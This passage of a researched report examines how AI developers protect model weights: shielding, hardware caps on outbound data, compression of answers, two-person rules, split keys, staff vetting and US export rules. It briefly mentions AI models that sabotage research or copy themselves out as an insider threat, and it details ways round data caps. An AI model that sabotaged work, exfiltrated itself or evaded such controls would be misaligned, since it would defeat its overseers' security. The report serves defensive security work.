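A state may have better methods than those in published research, but to take a terabyte in three months, it would need a leak about a thousand times faster than the fastest one in the table. Even the slowest one, however, would transmit a key in less than a day and a half. None of the 17 toolsets that ESET examined relied on emissions to cross the air gap, which fits the view that using a USB drive is easier.

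Shielding is therefore worth more for keys and other small secrets than for the weights. It weakens signals until a receiver outside the protected area cannot distinguish them from background noise. Thiergart and colleagues require metal or similar shielding against radio waves, and equipment that smooths the power supply so that an observer cannot read activity from the power line. These measures belong to a field that the US government calls TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues also forbid windows unless safety codes require them, and any such windows must be shielded and must not open. Racks in the Weight Enclaves must have additional shielded enclosures.

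Every pipe and cable that enters a shielded room is a possible gap in the shield, and AI data centres need large amounts of power and cooling. The draft bases its rules on those for SCIFs, the rooms the US government uses to handle intelligence secrets, and Thiergart and colleagues think AI data centres may need an updated version. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind.

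Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks should meet the NSA's full shielding specification or a reduced one, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. How much shielding is enough depends partly on what a company wants to protect. A company worried only about bulk theft of weights would still have to protect its keys, but it could justify less shielding than one that also wants to hide its algorithms.

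### Commercial models on classified networks

Some commercial models already run on government networks that are closed to the public. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, confirmed the deployment. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine.

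The announcements show that a developer can supply a leading model to run on a restricted government network. They do not by themselves establish that the network is air-gapped, because "classified" describes the information a network may carry, not how it connects to other networks.

Customers may want isolation for different reasons than developers do. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue in *Securing Intelligence* for air-gapped AI systems because of concerns about the security and privacy of users' data. An isolated system keeps a laboratory's questions from the model's developer and everyone else, but it also puts another copy of the developer's weights in a building that someone else guards.

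## Physical caps on outbound data

A company that sells access to a model cannot put it behind an air gap, because the model has to receive customers' questions and send back answers. The company can instead limit how much data leaves. One line carries questions in at full speed. The only line out runs through a device that cannot send more than a fixed number of bits per second, however much data the computers behind it send to it. Answers are much smaller than the weights, so the device can let through many answers while a copy of the weights would take months or years to send.

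### Why a cap survives a break-in

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. Most defences against remote theft depend on someone having foreseen the attacker's method, but a physical cap holds even if an intruder has an administrator's password or knows of a flaw in every server in the building.

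The argument works only if the intruder cannot change the cap. If software sets the limit, an intruder who controls that software can raise it, so designers prefer hardware that people can alter only in person. The cap also has to cover every route out, including maintenance connections, backups and the monitoring data that servers send to other offices.

### The SL5 Standard's rule

Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware-enforced cap on outbound data at the edge of each Weight Enclave, the isolated inner network that holds the weights. Companies must also monitor traffic and look for data hidden inside it, and the NIST control that the rule builds on calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. The cap is a backup to these measures and should keep the weights in "even if attempts go undetected".

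The rule applies to traffic between the enclave and the company's own air-gapped network, so it only has to allow enough data for staff and internal programs, which is far less than a public service sends out.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the rule assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the company needs different controls. Several measures help keep the outputs small. A program that handles large volumes of data can run inside the enclave and send out only its results. The enclave can remove the "thinking" text that a model writes before its answer, and pass on only the answer. A powerful model can also write a short plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model in the outer network to carry it out.

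The draft tells companies to base the limit on the size of the model and the attacker they expect, but lists the actual thresholds among its open questions.

### Setting the number

Since transfer time is size divided by rate, the highest safe cap is

C = S / T

where S is the amount of data a thief would need and T is how long the weights must stay safe. The cap also has to be at least L, the legitimate traffic at its busiest, or users will have to wait. A workable cap therefore exists only if L is smaller than S / T.

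S must be set below the file size, because weights can be compressed and a thief could then take less than the full file.

T depends on how much the company trusts its alarms. If it is confident of noticing a theft within a week, T can be a few weeks and the cap fairly loose. If it wants protection against a theft that nobody notices, T has to extend until the model is no longer worth stealing, which may be a year or more.

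The figures in this example are invented. A company has 2,000 gigabytes of weights and assumes that half of them would be enough for a thief. It wants the weights to stay safe for a year without relying on detection, so it caps outbound data at 1,000 gigabytes divided by 365 days, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. An average answer is 1,000 tokens, which takes up 2 kilobytes at 16 bits per token.

| | Small research service | Large public service |
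|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 500,000 | 100 million |
| Outbound data per day | 1 GB | 200 GB |
| Compared with the cap | 37% of it | 73 times as much |
| Time for ordinary answers to add up to 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 5 days |

The research service could more than double its traffic and stay under the cap, but the public service cannot run under it. Any cap high enough for the public service would also let 1,000 gigabytes leave in five days, so the company would have to detect and stop a theft within that time.

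Data centres that hold the same weights have to share one cap, because the amounts that leave each site add up. Ten sites would have to split the 2.7 gigabytes between them. The cap also slows the company's own transfers. Sending the full 2,000 gigabytes to a new site through the capped line would take two years, which is why large transfers travel on encrypted disks under the SL5 Standard.

### Making the answers smaller

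If a service's traffic is too large for a safe cap, the company can try to send the same answers in fewer bits. Rinberg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this.

The first method compresses text without losing any information. The sender and receiver both run the same small language model, which predicts each token of the answer from those before it. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the sender needs to identify the actual token. On real chatbot conversations, an ordinary small model reduced text to 18% of its original size. Versions of that model trained further on particular topics, such as programming or creative writing, reduced it to 9%, or to 10% when the system had to choose the topic from the user's question alone.

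The large model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, the best of ten rewrites compressed to 3.4% of the original size, about half the size of the most compressible of ten ordinary answers. Choosing answers for their compressibility changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the tests did not measure whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for learning.

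In the most extreme method, a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers each question with a single bit, and the small model revises its draft. For one word problem, one of the questions was whether the draft had interpreted the phrase "10 times more" correctly. The large model answered no, which identified the mistake.

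Applied to the invented public service, the three methods give roughly these results:

| Method | Size compared with the original | Outbound data per day | Compared with the 2.7 GB cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 200 GB | 73 times as much |
| Compression without loss | 9% | 18 GB | 6.6 times as much |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.4% | 6.8 GB | 2.5 times as much |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% | 0.125 GB | 5% of it |

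Only the ten-question method brings the service under the cap, and it has the weakest evidence. Rinberg and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family on problems that the large one, Opus, could solve and the small one, Haiku, at first got wrong. After ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have in real use.

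Much of the improvement occurred without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On AIME, a harder competition set, Haiku did better alone, at 11% compared with 7%. Opus's answers made little difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, where the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended work such as essays or advice, where there may be no single correct answer.

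Lossless compression is safer because the user receives exactly the same answer. But the two copies of the small model must make identical predictions, and tiny differences in how two machines do arithmetic can make a message unreadable. Network overhead also reduces the savings in the table. A standard internet packet needs at least 20 bytes of addressing information, many times more than ten bits, so a real system would have to send many answers together.

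Rinberg and colleagues suggest arranging models in layers, with stricter caps on more capable models. The most capable model would send out only yes-or-no answers, and a weaker "gateway" model would write the text that users see. The gateway model's weights would be easier to steal because its cap would be looser. That is acceptable if the danger from a stolen model rises with its capability. If the company considers every model above a certain size extremely dangerous, the layers may add nothing.

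### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outbound data, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The controls restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic whose volume looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits had a side benefit, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

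In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed limits on outbound data first among ten notable protections for weights. It described them as "network-level restrictions" that slow the theft of several terabytes of weights and make an attempt easier to detect. The description does not give a rate or mention hardware enforcement.

Anthropic's controls have a less ambitious aim than the SL5 Standard. They are meant to slow a theft until staff can catch it, whereas the SL5 cap is supposed to work even if nobody notices the theft. If software enforces Anthropic's limits, an intruder who takes over that software could bypass them. The controls still make theft harder for criminals and industrial spies, the main attackers they are meant to stop.

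Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, again lists outbound limits among ten controls, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the outbound limits have known gaps.

The public text of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, does not mention outbound caps, but it does show that the company changed its mind about isolation. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". An earlier version of the project, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), included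 "green lines" for limited remote connections. A hardware cap would fit naturally on such a connection, though the published goal does not mention one.

These documents cover only one company and do not show whether OpenAI, Google or other developers limit outbound data in similar ways. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware limits on output rate, so a developer would need them to reach that level.

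### Checking the answers themselves

A cap limits how many bits leave but does not check what they contain. Verifying that outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced can complement a cap, because less of the permitted traffic can then carry stolen data.

Anthropic has built a prototype of a related check that, according to the company, runs on the systems that serve customers and tests whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless error. The project was originally meant to detect attackers who alter a model after training, for example to sabotage the company's work. In its published description, Anthropic does not present the check as a defence against theft.

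### What a cap cannot limit

A cap on outbound data does not stop someone from carrying disks out of the building, and it is far too high to stop a cryptographic key from being sent out. The cap in the example is about 254,000 bits per second, so a 256-bit key could be sent in about a thousandth of a second.

A cap also does not prevent imitation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful imitation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes each, they would total 1 gigabyte, less than half of one day's allowance in the example. Compressing answers may increase this risk. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their compression methods would also let a dishonest user extract more proprietary information per bit.

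Anthropic uses other measures against imitation, such as showing users a summary of a model's thinking instead of the full text. It also has a small model shorten the remarks its Fable 5 model makes between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects that stealing the weights will become more attractive as models become harder to exploit through their answers.

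## On-site presence and two-person rules

A thief can get around a cap on outbound data by stealing disks or keys. Companies can make such thefts harder by requiring people to come to a particular room, often in pairs, to handle the weights or use the key that decrypts them.

### What a body in the room proves

A hacker working from abroad can attack many companies at once and try again after each failure, with little risk of arrest. If a system responds only to people standing in front of it, attackers have to recruit, coerce or send someone. Guards can search that person, and police can arrest them and ask who gave the orders.

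Two other controls are easy to confuse with presence, because they also involve a physical object or a second person.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A touch on a hardware key | Someone had the key and touched it when the system asked | Who that was, and where in the world |
| Remote approval by two people | Someone used two separate sets of credentials | Whether two people took part, and where they were |
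| Two people in the room | Two authorised people were there and could watch each other | Whether they are honest, and whether each understands what the other is doing |

OpenAI uses hardware keys to protect some customers' accounts. Since September 2026, individual security researchers with special access to its most cyber-capable models have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or lose that access, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. They can, for example, tap a small physical key against a phone. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that this security feature also disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, so a thief cannot use those to get around the key. However, the researcher can still sign in from anywhere, and the key protects access to a model's answers, not to its weights.

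Two-person rules vary in strictness. The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* requires two authorised people to use separate cards, keys or PINs to enter a highly sensitive area, but one of them could then leave. *Two-Person Rule*, a US Army course text on guarding nuclear and chemical weapons, requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to detect the other's mistakes or misconduct. Detecting misconduct takes knowledge as well as attention, because a guard sitting beside an engineer may not be able to tell a routine backup from a theft.

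### Red Zones under the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues divide a company's sites into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to the weights or other protected information, including researchers' workstations in a remote office, must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no such path, though they may be in the same building as a Red Zone.

Red Zones follow the US government's construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms where it handles intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing that people outside can't overhear conversations. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Fences and checks elsewhere on the site give guards a chance to notice intruders before they reach the zone.

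Every entrance is a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that a person cannot walk straight through. Sensors detect anyone trying to follow an employee in, and entrants must prove their identity in more than one way, so a borrowed badge is not enough. All equipment inside must be wired, and wireless devices, including phones, must stay outside.

The SCIF rules also set deadlines for responding to alarms. Guards have 15 minutes if staff lock all secret material in approved containers when they leave, but only five if the material stays out in the room. Staff can't lock a running rack of AI chips in a safe overnight, so a weights facility would presumably need the five-minute response.

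Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, unlike with a government SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification among their open questions. The doubt is reasonable, since the officer works for a company that wants its facility to open on time.

### Five levels of staff access

The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Checks and obligations increase with the level.

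| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation |
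| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company must log everything they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule called two-person integrity.

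Taken literally, these rules are hard to combine with ordinary research. Every workstation on the protected network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher at SenL-3 would need a custodian nearby all day. The company would have to either clear most of its research staff to the top level, which would defeat the purpose of keeping that group small, or employ many escorts. A looser rule for offices that hold no weights would avoid the problem but protect research secrets less well.

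### Dual authorisation and split keys

Two-person integrity controls who is in the room, while dual authorisation means the computers run certain commands only if two people approve them. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the commands, but emphasise operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian.

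Software can enforce the rule by waiting for two approvals, but an intruder who controls that software could skip the wait. A stronger method is to split the secret itself. Suppose k is the 256-bit key that decrypts the weights. The company generates 256 random bits, a, and gives them to one custodian. The other custodian gets

b = k ⊕ a

where ⊕ again gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Combining the shares in the same way, a ⊕ b, gives back k. Either share alone is a string of random bits that fits every possible key equally well, so a custodian who sells one share has sold nothing usable.

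With only two shares, the company loses the key if either custodian disappears. Threshold schemes avoid this. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of five custodians receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. The company also has to combine the shares inside hardware that never releases the key, or whoever is present could copy it.

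Dual authorisation and split keys do not require the two people to meet, but the draft indirectly does, because staff can reach the protected systems only from inside Red Zones.

### The root-key ceremony

The internet has relied for years on a key that people can use only by gathering in a guarded room. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. Computers check that these translations are genuine using a chain of digital signatures that leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, describes in *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* how it brings people together four times a year to use that key. Each ceremony normally produces the signatures needed for the next three months.

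Murphy (2020) explains in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that those attending include staff of ICANN and of Verisign, a company that helps run the system. They also include Trusted Community Representatives, outside experts who live in different parts of the world and meet only for ceremonies. The two sites are in California and Virginia.

The root key stays inside a hardware security module, a locked device that makes signatures. The electronic cards that activate the module stay at the site in safe-deposit boxes, and the representatives hold the physical keys to those boxes. A thief who robbed a representative at home would get a metal key but no card, and ICANN's staff could not get the cards without the representatives unless they drilled open the boxes.

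According to The Register (2020), participants in the key-signing ceremony pass fingerprint and retinal scanners, and nobody may enter or leave until the work is finished. The record is unusually complete. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the official page for one ceremony, contains the planned script and an annotated copy, film from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the security module. It also includes the computer's operating system with a digital fingerprint, so outsiders can examine the software. The times in the file names of the three signing logs are within about 12 minutes of one another, and most of the rest of the scheduled four and a half hours went on procedure.

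### When travel stopped in 2020

That ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020. By late March, some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. Kim Davies of IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, wrote that he lacked "high confidence" of reaching the normal quorum (Davies, 2020, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*). ICANN could not postpone the ceremony indefinitely. Murphy reports that ICANN's board saw a high risk of widespread outages if too few people could meet, and that in the worst case parts of the internet would fail in July.

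Davies had set out options for using three representatives' credentials in their absence. The representatives could send their keys ahead, or ICANN could drill open the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on the mailing list that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

ICANN chose the first option and moved the ceremony to El Segundo, California, near its staff in Los Angeles. Four representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to four staff members, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Only seven people were in the building. The representatives took part by video, and anyone could watch the live stream. The group also made enough signatures for nine months, so it would not have to meet again that year.

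The ceremony succeeded, but Myasoedov had a point. Four people still held the four keys, but they now worked for the same organisation and lived in the same area. For that one day, the representatives could have spotted misuse on the public video feed and raised the alarm, but they could no longer prevent it by staying away.

An AI company would have trouble copying that substitute, because it cannot broadcast its security procedures. It would do better to decide in advance who may replace an absent custodian, and to choose replacements who do not all report to the same manager. The NIST guidance behind the dual-authorisation rule also advises companies to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger public safety or the environment.

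The larger difference is that ICANN uses its root key four times a year and starts planning each ceremony six months ahead, whereas the machines that run a model need its weights all day. A ceremony would therefore suit rare events, such as creating the key that encrypts the weights or approving a disk that will carry them to another site. Requiring one every time a server restarted would be impractical in a data centre where hardware fails daily.

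### Reported practice at AI developers

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the changes included stricter staff vetting. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, also reports fingerprint scanners at the offices and offline computers for proprietary technology. Futurism mentions security airlocks and stronger physical protection at data centres. Under a policy called "information tenting", OpenAI also let fewer employees see sensitive algorithms or discuss them in shared spaces.

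These accounts all rest on the same newspaper report, so their agreement adds little confidence. The measures they describe are plausible first steps towards Red Zones. But fingerprint scanners and airlocks only control who comes in, so an authorised employee could still work alone inside.

Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the protections it announced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two people can give this form of dual authorisation from separate places, so it does not by itself require either of them to be in a guarded room.

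Keating (2026), in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes a physical delivery of model weights for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. An OpenAI representative reportedly arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage. The laboratory's own announcement did not describe the delivery, so the account of the briefcases depends on Keating's reporting, which included a visit to the laboratory.

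According to Keating, Venado moved to a secure network only in August, three months after the delivery. OpenAI may therefore have chosen couriers to protect the weights in transit rather than because the machine was already cut off from outside networks. After installation, the weights' safety depended on the laboratory's guards and staff.

### Insiders who act together

A two-person rule fails if both people are dishonest. Suppose a company has 20 custodians and a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them. These numbers are invented. The chance that it recruits at least one is

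1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and the chance that it recruits at least two is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

Requiring a second person makes an attempt to recruit insiders about eleven times less likely to succeed, not counting the difficulty of getting both recruits into the room together. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder.

The calculation assumes that each recruitment is independent, which understates the attackers' chances because a first recruit can tell them which colleagues have debts or grievances. The benefit of requiring a second person also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 custodians and the same 1% chance, the attackers would recruit at least two about 26% of the time, so a company that clears most of its researchers to SenL-5 loses much of that benefit.

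Insiders can also be AI models, and a custodian watching a colleague would not see what an AI agent was doing on the servers beside them. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to address much of this threat, but version 0.1 includes no measures designed specifically for such models.

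### How far a private employer can vet

Thiergart and colleagues model their disclosure form on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. But a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It has no access to intelligence files that might link an applicant to a foreign intelligence service.

State law restricts these checks further. In California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report (*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security, 2026). Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence,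 because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. But removing them would leave ordinary applicants less protected from secret and possibly mistaken files.

Many AI researchers have also spent much of their lives outside the United States. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, not by nationality alone, and for reserving the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

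Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can feasibly achieve, but they doubt that it is enough against the kind of attacker they describe. Companies may need government help, which could come through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then have to act on judgements that neither it nor the employee could examine.

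### Maintenance staff

Data centres need people to replace failed chips, repair pumps and service the power supply. Many of these people work for suppliers, who decide whom to send. Under the draft, a SenL-5 escort would stay with them continuously. But an escort who is an expert in AI may know little about cooling equipment, and could watch a technician install a hidden device without recognising it.

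The Aerospace Corporation lists a control that extends the access authorisation requirement to unescorted maintenance staff who work close to a protected system, even if their job does not involve it. In an AI facility, this would cover an unescorted electrician in the next aisle. Designers can reduce such visits by putting pumps and power equipment outside the Red Zone. However, Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how much of their power, cooling and fire-suppression systems separate Red Zones may share.

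### Knowledge that leaves in people's heads

Guards can search employees for disks as they leave, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, which a determined person could memorise. This is another reason to split keys and keep them inside hardware, so that no employee sees a complete one.

An idea for training models more efficiently has no such protection, because the researchers who use it have to understand it. Soundproof walls keep outsiders from overhearing it, and information tenting limits how many people know it. The SL5 draft's restrictions on custodians after they leave let the company sue a former employee who breaks them, but a lawsuit cannot make the idea secret again once that person has explained it to a competitor.

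## Legal limits on where weights and chips may be

Laws on where weights and chips may be work only through the threat of punishment, like a contract that forbids a former custodian to share secrets. Unlike a locked door, which stops a thief even if nobody is watching, a legal limit leaves the file as easy to copy as before, but changes who can lawfully hold, host or use it.

Whether such a rule works depends on detection and penalties. In the simplest model, a company has a financial reason to obey if

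p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the cost of the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a reseller could make $10 million by diverting chips and would lose $50 million if caught. Obeying pays only if the chance of detection is above 20%. Location checks and inspections raise p, and the threat of losing access to future chips raises F. US courts can't punish a foreign intelligence service, so for that kind of thief F is close to zero. The rule then has to work through the companies that the service might steal from, buy from or rent from.

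### The diffusion rule's treatment of weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, on the worldwide spread of AI chips and models. It included a new control on model weights. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), this control applied only to certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

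The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, and the threshold could rise over time. The rule exempted a model if its training took less computation than would be needed to match the best openly published model. Restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download would do little. Developers also remained free to publish their own weights.

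BIS required a licence to export covered weights to any destination, with a broad exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Those companies could receive weights without applying for a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain safeguards. The facility could be almost anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS would normally refuse applications from companies based outside the allied group.

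The rule depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where its servers were. A German company could have kept the weights in a well-guarded building in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would probably not have been allowed to keep them in Germany. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on controlled US chips, so a foreign developer could have needed US permission to move its own model.

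The safeguards resemble several of the physical controls in the SL5 Standard, though they are less strict:

- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- The main server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country.
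- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site's general security every year.
- Operators had to limit the rate at which data could leave through each interface to what its legitimate work required.

The last safeguard is a legal version of an outbound data cap. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the rule allowed the interface to offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions. For the earlier example's invented company, with 2,000 gigabytes of weights, the threshold is about 11 gigabytes a day. Its small research service, at 1 gigabyte a day, would be well below the threshold, and its public service, at 200 gigabytes a day, far above it. Unlike the SL5 Standard, the rule did not require hardware to enforce the limit.

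### Withdrawal without a replacement for weights

These requirements never had practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements.

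The replacement came in parts over 18 months. In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and issued new controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rescission also removed model weights as a category on the US control list. The storage safeguards were removed too, and the November rule restricts computing power rather than the weights.

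### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Between those two steps, the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much broader restriction on two models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters normally concern particular customers.

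News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence to send Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide" or to give a foreigner in any country access to them. It also covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives a foreign person access to controlled technology without anything leaving the United States.

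As worded, the order did not depend on where the weights were. A foreign engineer at Anthropic's offices in the United States needed a licence, but an American colleague in the same office did not. The order also made no distinction among foreign countries, so Canada and China faced the same requirement. The stated reason was narrower. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

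The order also treated using a model as equivalent to receiving it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department regarded remote access as a "release" of controlled technology, even though a customer who sends questions to Anthropic's servers never obtains the weights. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS lacked it.

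Anthropic said it could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department then lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government.

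The episode shows how quickly a legal limit can take effect when its target is a US company that intends to comply, but the order's legal basis is disputed. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The order did little to protect weights, because it cut off paying customers but would not have stopped someone who had already stolen a copy from using it.

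### The remote-access rule of November 2026

US law already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a company based in China, but the company could rent the chips from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS issued a rule to close this gap, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027.

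Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main provision requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

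Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer among several sites. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer later. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

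A second BIS provision, which does concern place, now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

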